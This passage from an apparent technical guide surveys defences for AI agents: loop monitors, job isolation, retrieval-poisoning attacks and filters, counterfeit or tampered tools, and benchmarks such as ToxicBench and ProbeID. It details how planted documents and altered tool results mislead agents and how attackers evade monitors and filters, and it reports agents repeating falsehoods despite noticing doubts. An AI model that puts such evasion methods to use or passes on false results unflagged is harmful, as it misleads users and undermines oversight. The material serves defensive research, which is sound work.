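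Many operators will have to add these limits themselves. Zhang and colleagues read the code of 95 public repositories for servers and connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of limit, and only one limited cost. When the researchers reported the problem, the maintainers of the protocol's Python library replied that the application running the agent should control what returns to the model's context.

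### Loop detection

A simple loop detector looks for repeated calls with the same parameters. An attacker can evade it by varying the tool's responses or spreading the loop across several tools. It can also flag agents that are working normally, since they repeat calls when they page through a long list or wait for a slow job.

Li and colleagues tested a more general monitor on the shopping agent. They measured how much the agent normally reasons in each turn, then stopped any run in which the reasoning in a turn exceeded the average by a set number of standard deviations.

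| Alarm threshold | Attack success | Honest tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 87% | 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 80% | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 70% | 84% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 58% | 72% |
| 1 standard deviation | 38% | 55% |

Each tighter setting stopped more attacks but also blocked more legitimate work. The attacks that got through were nearly as harmful as before because they spread the extra reasoning over many turns. Filtering out web content that seemed irrelevant involved a similar tradeoff. A setting that reduced attack success to 48% also reduced accuracy on legitimate tasks from 95% to 64%.

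The researchers also explain that ordinary safeguards miss the attack because they usually respond to wrong actions, policy violations or a change of goal, and an agent that is slowly doing the right thing shows none of these. Verified progress is a better signal. In Chen and colleagues' design, the software checks the business system itself to see whether a subtask is complete, for instance by looking up an order record, and ignores the agent's own claim.

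An operator should review a sample of the jobs that the detector stops. If many were still making progress, the detector is too sensitive. It is probably not sensitive enough if jobs run for a long time without producing a new result or setting off an alarm.

### Isolating jobs

Isolation gives each job its own share of memory, disk space and processing time, so a runaway job exhausts only its own share. After Luo and colleagues reported a flaw in AutoGPT, its developers limited each download to 100 MB and each working directory to 1 GB, and made the software delete each directory when its task ends.

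These limits affect long tasks first. An agent that reviews scientific literature may need more papers than its quota allows, and a follow-up session may need files that the software has already deleted. Developers told the researchers that they keep so much data because they can't predict what an agent will need later.

When isolation fails, unrelated jobs slow down or crash together. An attacker can fill the disk almost to its limit so that an honest user's next request exceeds it, and the failure may then be logged under the honest user's name. Recording each job's usage helps operators find the real cause.

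### Smaller fallback models

An operator can move a job to a cheaper model when the main one is overloaded or the job has used too much of its budget. *ReasoningBomb* gives some reason to expect savings, since the same puzzles drew 21,538 tokens from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but 4,148 from DeepSeek-V3, which does not produce a separate reasoning trace. However, DeepSeek-V3 is not a small model, and the study did not test switching models as a defence.

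A weaker backup model may fail at the hard tasks the operator chose the stronger one for. It may also be easier to deceive. In the tests of false search results described earlier, the older models gave wrong verdicts more often than the newer ones. An attacker could therefore overload the main model first, then feed false information to its backup.

Completion rates can hide this failure because the fallback model finishes its jobs. The operator needs to track how many jobs the fallback model handles and how often it is right on questions with known answers.

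### Saved progress

An agent that saves its progress can resume an interrupted job from the last completed part. Chen and colleagues' system records each subtask that the software has verified, and draws on a separate budget for recovery that is never refilled. If that budget were refilled, an attacker could exploit an endless series of recoveries. In their experiments, the full system kept total token use within bounds and preserved performance on honest tasks. It requires the operator to define each subtask in advance and verify its completion, which is easier for processing a refund than for open-ended research.

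Keeping everything in the context would also preserve the attacker's padding. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping all earlier tool results, deleting them, and replacing them with short factual summaries produced by fixed rules. Keeping everything cost 21 to 36% more than the alternatives. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with another, compared with only 2 with each provider when the results were deleted.

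If saved progress isn't working, the log will show the same subtask restarting repeatedly, or the recovery budget running out while the number of completed subtasks stays the same.

### How a false answer passes every check

Every defence in this section can work perfectly, and the agent in the store example can still report Store A. The agent uses few tokens, repeats nothing and stays within its quotas. If the software saves the agent's progress, it records the query as complete.

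Some of these defenses can also create or preserve false beliefs. An agent that reaches its cap may answer from incomplete evidence, as Fable 5 had to do when it ran out of searches in Sánchez's test. An agent in that position should instead return the job as unfinished, along with what it has established so far. Saved progress can also carry a falsehood past a restart, just as long-term memory can.

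### When the checks are too slow

Checking an agent's beliefs also uses limited time and money. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens. If the company must order stock by noon, a verified answer at one o'clock comes too late. Staff who keep waiting for checks will also be tempted to turn them off.

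*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can also stall an agent by sufficiently slowing a safety check it depends on, and that a time limit on the check forces the operator to choose between letting unchecked actions through and blocking legitimate work.

An operator can make that choice in advance for each kind of action. For the store question, the software could reserve enough budget for one query to the original sales rows. If that query times out, the agent could still show the answer to a person, marked as unchecked, but hold back the stock order.

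## Defending the documents an agent retrieves

An agent that answers from company files or the web reads only the few documents that retrieval software picks. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants documents so that the agent fetches them and accepts their claims.

### How retrieval ranks documents

Most of these systems rank documents by meaning. A small model, the retriever, converts the question and every document into lists of numbers called embeddings, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, describe the standard procedure: score each document's embedding against the question's, then pass the k highest-scoring documents to the language model. A common score is cosine similarity:

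similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. It measures whether a document is about the question, so a false document can score as high as a true one.

Suppose someone asks the store agent which store had the highest revenue, and the agent fetches three documents. The scores here are invented.

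| Document | Similarity | Fetched? |
|---|---|---|
| Planted note naming Store A | 0.91 | Yes |
| Annual sales summary naming Store B | 0.78 | Yes |
| Newsletter for store managers | 0.66 | Yes |
| Revenue by region | 0.61 | No |
| Staff handbook | 0.22 | No |

If the planted note had scored 0.60, the model would not have received it. Three such notes, all scoring above 0.78, would have displaced the sales summary and left the model with no evidence for Store B.

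### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions a planted document must meet to attack retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of fetching documents and answering from them. The document meets the retrieval condition if it scores high enough to be among the k documents the retriever fetches. It meets the generation condition if it leads the model to the attacker's answer once the model reads it.

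The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeated the question would score very high but give the model no information. Zou and colleagues therefore split each planted text into one part that matches the question and another that contains the false claim. When the attacker can't examine the retriever, the first part is the question itself.

With five planted texts per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time or more. It succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, even though the collection held 2,681,468 legitimate texts. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model. Such an attacker might edit Wikipedia, publish a website or, as an insider, add a file to a company's private collection.

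Five planted texts work so well partly because they often displace all other passages from the retrieved results. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested the released attack texts with a retriever that fetches five passages. For 86 of 100 questions, all five passages it fetched were planted.

### Attacks that need only one document

A single planted document usually has to compete with accurate ones, so newer attacks include a reason to disregard them. CorruptRAG (2025) presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as the latest information. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports the false answer with invented evidence and an appeal to authority. ToxicRAG (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses invented events that supposedly changed the answer and an invented group of institutions that accept the change. For the store question, such a document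 might say that Store B led in the first report but that an audit later moved the sales to Store A.

Honest documents also report corrections, which makes these attacks hard to dismiss. An agent that distrusted every update would be stuck with old information.

Lu and colleagues compared the attacks by planting one document per question. They used 100 questions from each of three collections and four small models from the Llama and Qwen families. HotpotQA contains questions that require more than one document, and MS MARCO contains web search questions. The table shows the range of success rates across the four models.

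| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

These rates probably overstate the danger to a large collection. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so the retriever was almost certain to fetch a planted one. The MS MARCO index had 9,139 clean passages, and the retriever fetched a planted document for only 66% of ToxicRAG's questions. The attack succeeded on about 62% of the questions, so it seems to have worked nearly every time the model saw a planted document.

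The most effective wording also depends on the model. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) presents an attack that uses one document of at most 100 words, which names the correct answer and explicitly denies it. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, in case it triggered the model's existing knowledge. In tests on eight models from four vendors, the denial was the most influential part of the document. The attack was stronger than its rivals on some models and weaker on others, and none of the five defences tested protected every model.

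### A second ranking stage

Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate document and reorders the candidates. The first stage compares separate embeddings of the question and the document, so a document scores higher if it contains the question. A reranker can detect that the question doesn't fit the surrounding text.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained rerankers only on honest documents. They also appended the question to every candidate, so that a planted document gained nothing by repeating it. The retriever fetched 100 candidates and the reranker kept five. On Natural Questions, with five planted documents and the model Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the basic CorruptRAG attack fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. The rate for its reworded version fell from 85.0% to 27.2%, and the rate for PoisonedRAG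 fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. Without an attack, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 37.4%.

The researchers then designed an attack for systems with rerankers. It uses coherent, confident prose that stays on the question, and changes about 1% of the characters to raise the reranker's score. The attack succeeded 72.2% of the time with five documents and 58.6% with one. On MS MARCO, it succeeded 31.6% of the time with one document.

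An attacker needs access to a reranker's internals to choose the character changes, but many rerankers are public, and changes tuned on one also worked against another. Even without the character changes, attacks using five documents succeeded 63.0% of the time. A reranker is worth having because it stops crude attacks and improves ordinary answers, but it won't stop an attacker who designs documents to get past one.

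### Controls on who may add documents

The most direct defence is to keep planted documents out of the collection. The retail company could allow only its finance system to add sales records, require a second person to approve changes to reference pages, and exclude the general staff wiki when the agent answers revenue questions.

These controls work only if the attacker has no trusted account, so they fail against a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password. They also can't stop anyone from publishing on the open web. Even so, they may be the most neglected option. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of the 64 attack papers they reviewed start by tampering with the stored knowledge, but only 4 of 56 defence papers focus on protecting that knowledge or tracing errors back to it.

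All the success rates above apply only after an attacker has got a document into the collection. *One Shot Dominance* mainly used public sources such as Wikipedia, and lists private collections with strict access controls as an open question. A company with a well-guarded collection therefore can't use these figures to estimate its risk.

### Fluency filters

Fluency filters, such as the perplexity filter described earlier, work when the attacker's text is strange, as it often is when a program has searched for character strings that the retriever scores highly. They are much less useful when a language model wrote the planted text in ordinary prose.

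Yang and colleagues found that their planted documents were somewhat less fluent than legitimate ones on average, but the two ranges overlapped so much that any cut-off would misclassify many documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a perplexity filter missed all of the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions. The same filter missed only 6% of the passages that the researchers had generated from a template and planted in a medical collection. A filter can therefore look excellent if its designers test it on clumsy text they produced themselves.

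### Similarity and clustering tests

Other filters compare the fetched documents with one another. Five texts written to support the same false answer tend to resemble each other, so a filter can group similar documents and remove any group whose members are suspiciously alike. This method misses a single planted document, and it may also remove honest documents that repeat the same facts.

TrustRAG, a defence that starts with such a clustering step, can remove every document the agent retrieves. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code on the original PoisonedRAG texts. When the clustering step received the five planted passages and five honest ones, it removed 99.6% of the planted passages and 12.2% of the honest ones. But when it received only the five passages that the retriever ranked highest, which were usually all planted, it removed everything for 84 of 100 questions. This prevented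 a false belief, but it also denied the agent the capability to look things up.

A related defence rewords the question before the search, relying on the attacker having matched the question's exact wording. It reduced the success rate of Yang and colleagues' attack only slightly, from 72.2% to 63.8%. The full TrustRAG system reduced it to 48.0%, but raised the time for 100 questions from about 3 minutes to 17. Voting across documents, which a later section covers, needs enough legitimate documents to outvote the planted ones.

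### Layered filters

A layered filter applies several tests, so that an attacker has to pass all of them. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three:

| Layer | Test | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embed the documents again with a second model, group them and keep the largest group | Most fetched documents are honest, and the planted ones fall outside the main group |
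| 2 | Compare the question with the first 20 tokens of each document | The attacker copied the question into the document |
| 3 | Ask a language model to answer from memory, then remove documents that contradict it | The model already knows the right answer |

The recommended setting always uses the first two layers and calls the third only when they disagree. With five planted texts per question and 50 documents fetched, this setting cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG's attack from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. It raised accuracy under attack on Natural Questions from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% without an attack.

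Nearly all of this protection came from the second layer, which alone reduced success on Natural Questions to 4%. An attacker can get around it by rephrasing the question. Rephrased texts were fetched almost as often as the originals, and the second layer removed hardly any of them. The rephrased attack succeeded 32% of the time with the first two layers on. Running the third layer on every question reduced that to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

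The third layer would not help with the store question, because a language model has no memory of a private company's sales to compare the documents with. Bin Munir and colleagues tried ten questions about events after the model's training, and the third layer abstained on all ten. The first two layers still removed every planted document in that test, but an attacker who rephrased the question would have had to get past only the first layer. The researchers have also not tested an attacker who knows which second model the first layer uses.

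### Why good ranking is not enough

Many detectors give each document a suspicion score. Researchers often summarise these scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. But an operator has to choose a cut-off and remove the documents that score above it, and AUROC doesn't show whether that cut-off is well chosen.

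Suppose honest documents score between 0.05 and 0.20, planted ones score about 0.90, and the operator sets the cut-off at 0.50. An attacker then changes the style of the planted documents, and their scores fall to 0.30. The planted documents still rank above every honest one, so the AUROC is still 1, but the filter lets them all through because they score below the cut-off.

Kumar and Sahaym produced this failure with a detector they trained themselves. On a medical collection, it caught every planted document in the original test. Those documents were unusually short, so the researchers padded them to normal length with real words in random order. The detector's AUROC fell only from 1.000 to 0.953, but the share of planted documents it missed rose from zero to 98.6%. The share missed by TrustRAG's clustering step rose from zero to 82.7%.

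The detector had learned to treat short length as a sign that a document was poisoned. When retrained without document length as an input, it missed only 2.6% of the padded documents.

Moving the cut-off can repair part of this damage. An operator can choose it using only honest documents, for example by setting it where the filter removes 5% of them. At that setting, the original detector would have missed 32.1% of the padded documents instead of 98.6%. However, the filter would keep removing honest documents even when nobody is attacking.

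No cut-off helps if the detector's scores fail to separate poisoned documents from genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym's most effective edit took a genuine passage, changed only the target fact and matched the usual length. On Natural Questions, this reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.518, barely better than guessing, and the detector missed 94.8% of these documents. The retriever still fetched 86% of them. In the store example, the poisoned document would be a copy of the real sales summary with the store's name changed. It would be as fluent and relevant as the original, so its style would not reveal the change.

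### Shortcuts that inflate test results

A detector can score well on a benchmark by recognising how the researchers made the planted documents. The main shortcut comes from PoisonedRAG, whose released code puts the target question at the start of every planted text. In Kumar and Sahaym's test on Natural Questions, a filter that only looked for the question caught every planted passage and removed 2.5% of genuine ones.

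RAGuard, a published filter that checks for uneven fluency within a document and unusual similarity to the question, did worse than the trivial check. It missed 19.1% of planted passages and removed 6.5% of honest ones. When the researchers deleted the question from the planted passages and changed nothing else, RAGuard missed 76.3%. The retriever still fetched 93% of the shortened passages, so an attacker would have lost little by leaving the question out. The 93% figure comes from a collection of about 24,000 documents and would be lower in one with millions.

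Document length is the other common shortcut. In one published evaluation, every genuine document had exactly 100 words and the planted ones had 119 to 162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly.

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. At least eight, including the main TRIS experiments, used planted texts that contained the question, and five others used planted texts that a filter could detect by length or repetition. Twelve did not report how many honest documents the filter removed at the cut-off it used. Without that number, a useless filter can look effective. On a financial collection, for example, Kumar and Sahaym's version of TrustRAG's clustering step missed under 1% of planted documents but removed 66.5% of honest ones.

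The study evaluated only 40 questions per collection, with one retriever and no reranker, and most of the filters were the researchers' own versions of published designs. The two shortcuts helped predict which collections would produce inflated results, but not how well a particular filter would do against a particular attack. The experiment that deleted the question is the most convincing because it used the original attack texts and changed nothing else.

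An operator comparing filters should ask for the share of planted documents each filter misses and the share of legitimate documents it removes, both measured at the same cut-off. The test should also include planted texts that don't contain the question and have the same range of lengths as legitimate documents.

### How many honest documents a filter removes

When planted documents are rare, a filter with even a modest error rate can remove many more legitimate documents than planted ones. Suppose the company's agent answers 1,000 questions and fetches ten documents for each, and 10 of those 10,000 documents are planted. With RAGuard's error rates on the original PoisonedRAG passages, the filter would catch about 8 of the planted documents and remove about 649 legitimate ones.

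In general, the number of honest documents lost for each planted document caught is

f × (1 − p) / [(1 − m) × p]

where p is the share of fetched documents that are planted, f is the share of honest documents the filter removes, and m is the share of planted documents it misses. Here that is 0.065 × 0.999 / (0.809 × 0.001), or about 80. With the error rates for passages that don't contain the question, it is more than 250.

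This problem is hard to see in a typical experiment because so many of the documents are planted. If half of the 10,000 documents were planted, the same filter would remove 4,045 planted documents and 325 honest ones, so 93% of what it removed would be planted. In the company's case, just over 1% of the removed documents are planted.

The filter would have to remove fewer than about 1 in 1,200 honest documents to lose no more than one for each planted document it catches. Confirming such a low rate takes a test with many thousands of honest documents, but Kumar and Sahaym set their cut-offs using at most 200.

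The harm from a filter's mistakes depends on which documents it removes. If the mistakes were independent, about half of the questions would lose at least one legitimate document. This matters little when several documents contain the same answer, but if the filter removes the only sales summary and leaves the planted note, it helps the attacker.

A simple cost rule gives the point at which removal is worthwhile. Let r be the cost of letting a planted document through divided by the cost of removing an honest one. If a document has probability x of being planted, removing it is the cheaper choice when

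x > 1 / (1 + r)

In the company's case, a document that the filter flags has about a 1.2% chance of being planted. Removing it makes sense only if missing a planted document does more than about 80 times as much harm as losing an honest one. That might be true for a large payment but probably not for a routine question. The rule also requires an accurate probability, and a detector's estimates may become inaccurate once attackers change their methods.

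Controls on who may add documents can reduce the number of honest documents that a filter removes. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 fetched documents come from sources that outsiders can edit, and all 10 planted documents are among them. If the company filters only those sources, it still catches about 8 planted documents but loses 64 honest ones instead of 649. This result depends on the other sources containing no planted documents, because the filter would no longer check them.

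## Checking what tools report

An agent can also receive false information from a tool it calls. Even if the retail company removed every planted note from its document collection, its agent could still read "Store A" in the result of a database query. In a false tool response, the tool runs and reports success, but an attacker has altered or fabricated the result. The attacker adds no command, so a filter that looks for commands has nothing to catch.

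### How a working tool returns a false result

The most direct way to falsify a genuine tool's answers is to take over the server behind it. The tool keeps its name, description and address. An attacker can also falsify the answers without changing the tool, by tampering with the database it reads.

An attacker can also offer the agent a fake copy of a genuine tool. Agents usually choose a tool by reading its description, and anyone can publish a tool in the open registries for the Model Context Protocol. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) started with a genuine tool's description and had a language model rewrite it until a test agent picked the attacker's copy instead. Agents chose the copy 83% of the time on average, and GPT-5, which had played no part in the rewriting, chose it up to 92% of the time. Five detectors for malicious tools flagged at most 4.25% of the descriptions.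 The selection rates apply once the copy is among the tools the agent can choose from. When the agent calls the copy, it sees only the message the copy returns, not what the copy did to produce it.

A successfully completed task may not reveal a counterfeit tool either. In 1,500 trials in *SINGED* (2026), agents ran a counterfeit tool 167 times and completed the task each time. Some agents never ran the counterfeit when they had three tools to choose from, but ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only one available. They had avoided it earlier because they had a safe alternative, not because they recognised it as counterfeit.

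A tool can also change after the company approves it, even if the company fixes the version number. *ProbeID* sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 public servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed while their recorded versions stayed the same. Three of these were weather tools, whose responses changed with the weather. A fourth, which recommends Amazon documentation, drifted further from its original answers until they no longer matched at all by day 55. The other three changed after a reinstall because their developers had allowed a range of versions for one of the underlying libraries. *ProbeID* found no evidence of malice, but an attacker could also change a tool's responses without changing its recorded version.

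Finally, someone between the agent and the tool can alter the data in transit, or redirect the agent to a different server by falsifying the record that maps the server's name to an address. Some defences don't cover this. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), for example, restricts what an agent may do but assumes that nothing the agent retrieves was altered in transit. An encrypted connection that verifies the server's identity prevents most of these attacks, but it doesn't protect the agent from false answers sent by a compromised server.

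### How readily agents accept false results

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of three tools used by 14 models: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. The table shows how often, on average, an agent's final answer contained the plausible falsehood the researchers had inserted.

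| Tool | All questions | Questions the model could answer without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summarising model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculation | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column is more worrying because it covers problems the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Relying on a search result isn't a fault in itself, since people give agents tools to supply what the model doesn't know. But the GPT models in the study solved 85 to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided and still adopted the false result on 49 to 60% of the problems they could solve.

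More capable models did better, but still not well enough to rely on. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the falsehood about half the time. On questions they could answer without searching, they did so 33 to 40% of the time.

In their written reasoning, some models questioned the tool's result, and in some cases wrote down the correct answer, but they still gave the user the false one and rarely included a warning. An operator who counts how often an agent expresses doubt would therefore overestimate how often it avoids the error.

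### ToxicBench

Tao and Yin built the ToxicBench benchmark to study what agents do when they can still access the true data. A proxy runs the real tool and edits the result before passing it to the agent. The source tables never change, so an agent that goes back to them can still find the right answer. Each task runs once with the edit and once without, using the same question, data, model and agent software.

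Some edits change a quantity, for example by multiplying a total or using the wrong denominator for a rate. Others change what a quantity refers to, by swapping two labels, exchanging the meanings of two columns, or supplying an outdated data dictionary.

The main test ran GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks in three common agent frameworks. The agents succeeded on 92 to 99% of tasks when tool results were clean, but only 59 to 67% when the results had been edited, a fall of 26 to 39 percentage points depending on the framework.

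That fall understates the harm, because the edit reached the agent in only 74 to 86% of the runs. In the others, the agent never made a call that the proxy could alter. In 27 to 53% of the runs where the edit did reach it, again depending on the framework, the agent adopted the false conclusion without checking it or expressing doubt.

Other models had the same weakness. On a subset of 34 numerical tasks, average success fell from 99% to 49% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 99% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 86% to 53% for a Qwen model.

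The kind of edit also affected whether the agents checked. Across the three models and three frameworks, they went back for fresh evidence in an average of 67% of cases after receiving an outdated data dictionary, but in only 21% after a swapped label.

### Why plausibility checks miss a swapped name

Suppose Store A made $310,000 and Store B made $450,000, and an attacker swaps the two names in the list. The amounts don't change, so neither do the total, the average, the highest value or the number of stores. Any check that uses only the amounts, however strict, will give the same result for the false list as for the true one. Even reconciling the total with the company's accounts would find nothing wrong.

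A check can catch the swap only if it uses the store's name as well as the figure. For example, adding up Store A's individual sales would give $310,000, not the reported $450,000. In one ToxicBench task, the tool similarly returned a correct figure for an experiment but attached it to the control group instead of the treatment group. An agent that accepted the result repeated the error, while one that reread the rows matched the figure to the right group.

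### When a second attempt helps

Tao and Yin then compared three ways of giving an agent another chance, using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. In a plain second attempt, the agent answers the original question again without seeing its first answer, and the new answer replaces the old one. In the second method, the agent receives its first answer as an untrusted claim and has to check it against the source data. The third method adds a checklist to both attempts, with items such as units, denominators and whether each value belongs to the right name.

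| Method | Success with edited results | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.89 | 16.91 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 1.00 | 35.89 seconds |
| Check the first answer | 0.90 | 33.62 seconds |
| Check with a checklist | 0.97 | 39.79 seconds |

The explicit checking instructions did no better than trying again, and every method at least roughly doubled the time. It is less clear that checking the first answer is worse than a plain retry, because people who graded a separate sample of 20 tasks gave both methods a perfect score. The automatic grader had given the checking method only 0.80.

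The plain retry may have beaten the single attempt because the proxy altered only the first suitable result in each run, so a second attempt could read clean data. This setup resembles a temporary fault or an attacker who gets one chance, but a compromised server could return the same false label every time.

A smaller experiment tested how much unaltered evidence matters, using 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The tool returned each answer as a number and in two pieces of text. When the researchers altered only the number, the agent still got 20 questions right, and when they altered all three, it got none right. They then gave the agent a new result, and either restarted it from the question or asked it to review its earlier work. Each question went through this stage twice.

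When the new result was clean, all 48 retries and 47 of the 48 reviews were correct. When all three forms were altered again, no retry or review was correct. Accuracy here depended almost entirely on the evidence rather than on the instruction to review, although the experiment can't show how much of the plain retry's earlier gain came from clean data.

The true answers remained available throughout, because the researchers had altered only the requested figure and left the raw rows and every other calculation alone. An agent could have checked a suspicious average by dividing a sum by a count. None of the agents that received the altered result a second time successfully made such a query.

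In a larger test, the proxy could alter results repeatedly. Tao and Yin found that in 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned altered data. So a log entry showing that an agent checked its answer gives little reason to trust that answer unless the entry also records where the evidence came from.

All of ToxicBench's checks go back to the same source files, so none of them could have detected a falsified sales table. Its main tables also have only 3 to 12 rows each, which makes them much easier to re-read than the tables in a real company's database.

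Yang and colleagues had more success with instructions to verify, which reduced the use of false results from all three of their tools while largely preserving accuracy when the results were correct. The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues compared the instructions with no instructions, rather than with a second attempt, and the model could recall or work out the answers to many of their questions. No model can recall a private company's sales, so for the store question the instruction helps only if it leads the agent to better evidence.

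### Testing whether a tool has changed

*ProbeID* tests the tool instead of the answer. When an operator approves a tool, the software sends it a set of test requests, or probes, and stores the responses. Before an agent later uses the tool, the software repeats some of the probes, chosen at random and in secret. It removes details that are expected to change, such as timestamps, and then compares the new responses with the stored ones.

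The comparison gives each pair of responses a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and averages them over m probes:

distance from the approved tool = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

If the average is above a set threshold, the software refuses the tool. If several tools claim to be the same one, it picks the closest match, or none of them if the two closest are too similar to separate. Copying a description doesn't help an impostor, because the comparison doesn't use descriptions.

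The researchers tested this on 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced the genuine tools with altered versions with the same names. To identify false results, they also sent each of the agent's calls to the genuine server and compared the answers.

Without the check, 93 of 1,476 calls returned a false result, affecting 15 of the 16 tasks. With it, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting 9 tasks, and the software refused another 102 calls. It refused none when the tools were genuine. Measured task success was 1.000 both with and without the check, so it reflected neither the harm nor the improvement. Refusals may also let an attacker who can't plant a false answer get a useful tool blocked.

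All the remaining false results came from two tools whose probes never triggered the altered behaviour. One stored arrays of numbers, and the probes queried an array without first creating it. The other accepted so few kinds of input that only seven different probes were possible. More probes of the same kind would not have helped with either tool.

A narrowly targeted change is harder still to find. If an altered tool gives false answers to a share φ of possible requests, the chance that at least one of m random probes encounters a false answer is

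1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ

If a tool is wrong on one request in 20, 32 probes have about an 81% chance of catching at least one error. If it is wrong on one request in 10,000, even 512 probes have only a 5% chance. An attacker who swaps labels only when someone asks for the best-selling store would probably cause errors at the lower rate.

One false answer may not trigger a refusal either, because the threshold has to allow for chance variation. In a separate test, tools that were wrong on one request in 20 passed 14 of 22 times, even with the full set of probes. The researchers then designed a stricter rule, which refused every replacement whose responses to the full set differed from the genuine tool's by more than that tool's normal variation.

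ProbeID also can't detect anything that a tool does without changing its responses. If an attacker had already compromised the tool when the operator approved it, the stored responses would be false too, and the software would treat them as correct. A genuine tool that reads a tampered database might also pass if the tampering doesn't affect any of the probes. The method only checks that a tool behaves as it did before, so a tool can pass and still give false answers.

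The number of calls is another constraint. A full check can take 512, which means minutes on a slow remote tool. Requiring exact matches needs far fewer probes, but it suits only tools that always give the same response to the same request, which 16 of the 59 public tools did not.

### When noticing the false data changes nothing

A check can detect false data without changing the agent's advice. In *AgentDrift*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations between clients and a financial advice agent, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. The manipulation replaced each stock's risk score r, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 6 − r, so the riskiest stocks appeared safest. It also changed other figures and news headlines to match.

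In the conference version, *Sell Me This Stock*, agents running on eight models received manipulated data and recommended something too risky for the client in 65 to 99% of turns. In the earlier version, agents on seven models made unsuitable recommendations in 46 to 78% of turns even in clean sessions, where the data was accurate, partly because they had only ten stocks to choose from. The manipulation therefore accounts only for the increase over the clean-session rate.

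The usual quality score barely changed because it measured whether the stocks were good picks in general, not whether they suited the client. About 80% of the risk scores the agents cited were exact copies of the manipulated values.

Asking the agents to verify their own recommendations failed because they consulted the same manipulated data again. Another check compared the data with the model's prior knowledge of the stocks. On one leading model, this check flagged the manipulation in 99 to 100% of turns, but the agent kept reasoning from the false scores, and its advice was no more suitable overall.

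The agent can discount a warning placed in its context, since the warning is only more text. An operator therefore needs software outside the model that acts on the warning, for example by withholding any recommendation above the client's risk limit. *Sell Me This Stock* concludes that this suitability check should use a data source the agent cannot influence.

Small manipulations can also evade monitoring and still affect an agent's recommendations. When Wu and colleagues moved each risk score by no more than one point, monitors that checked for large discrepancies did not detect the changes, but the agents' recommendations still shifted 61% as much as in the full attack. Biased headlines also shifted the recommendations, even when no numbers were altered.

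### When the false result comes from the agent's own simulator

Some researchers propose giving agents a world model, which is trained to predict what an action would do. An agent could use one to try out a command before running it on a real computer. The prediction then serves as a tool result, and it can be false even if nobody has tampered with any tool.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that deletes temporary files from a project folder. The script gets the folder's location from a setting that exists only on some systems. The simulator predicts a harmless clean-up, as if the setting were there. On the real machine the setting is missing, and the script deletes system programs instead. An attacker can exploit this without controlling the simulator, just by getting the agent to consider an action whose result the simulator will predict wrongly.

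The researchers tested the only two public computer-terminal simulators they knew of, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 short scripts designed to be difficult. They compared each prediction with what happened when the script ran in an isolated environment. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, which signals whether a program succeeded, for 91% of the scripts, but predicted the exact output for only 48%. For Code World Model, the figures were 77% and 23%. Checking only whether the simulators had correctly predicted success or failure would have missed most of the errors.

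The worst results came from scripts that depended on the outside world, such as the state of a network connection. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the right output for 5% of these scripts. In one case, both simulators reported that a network connection was up when the machine didn't have one.

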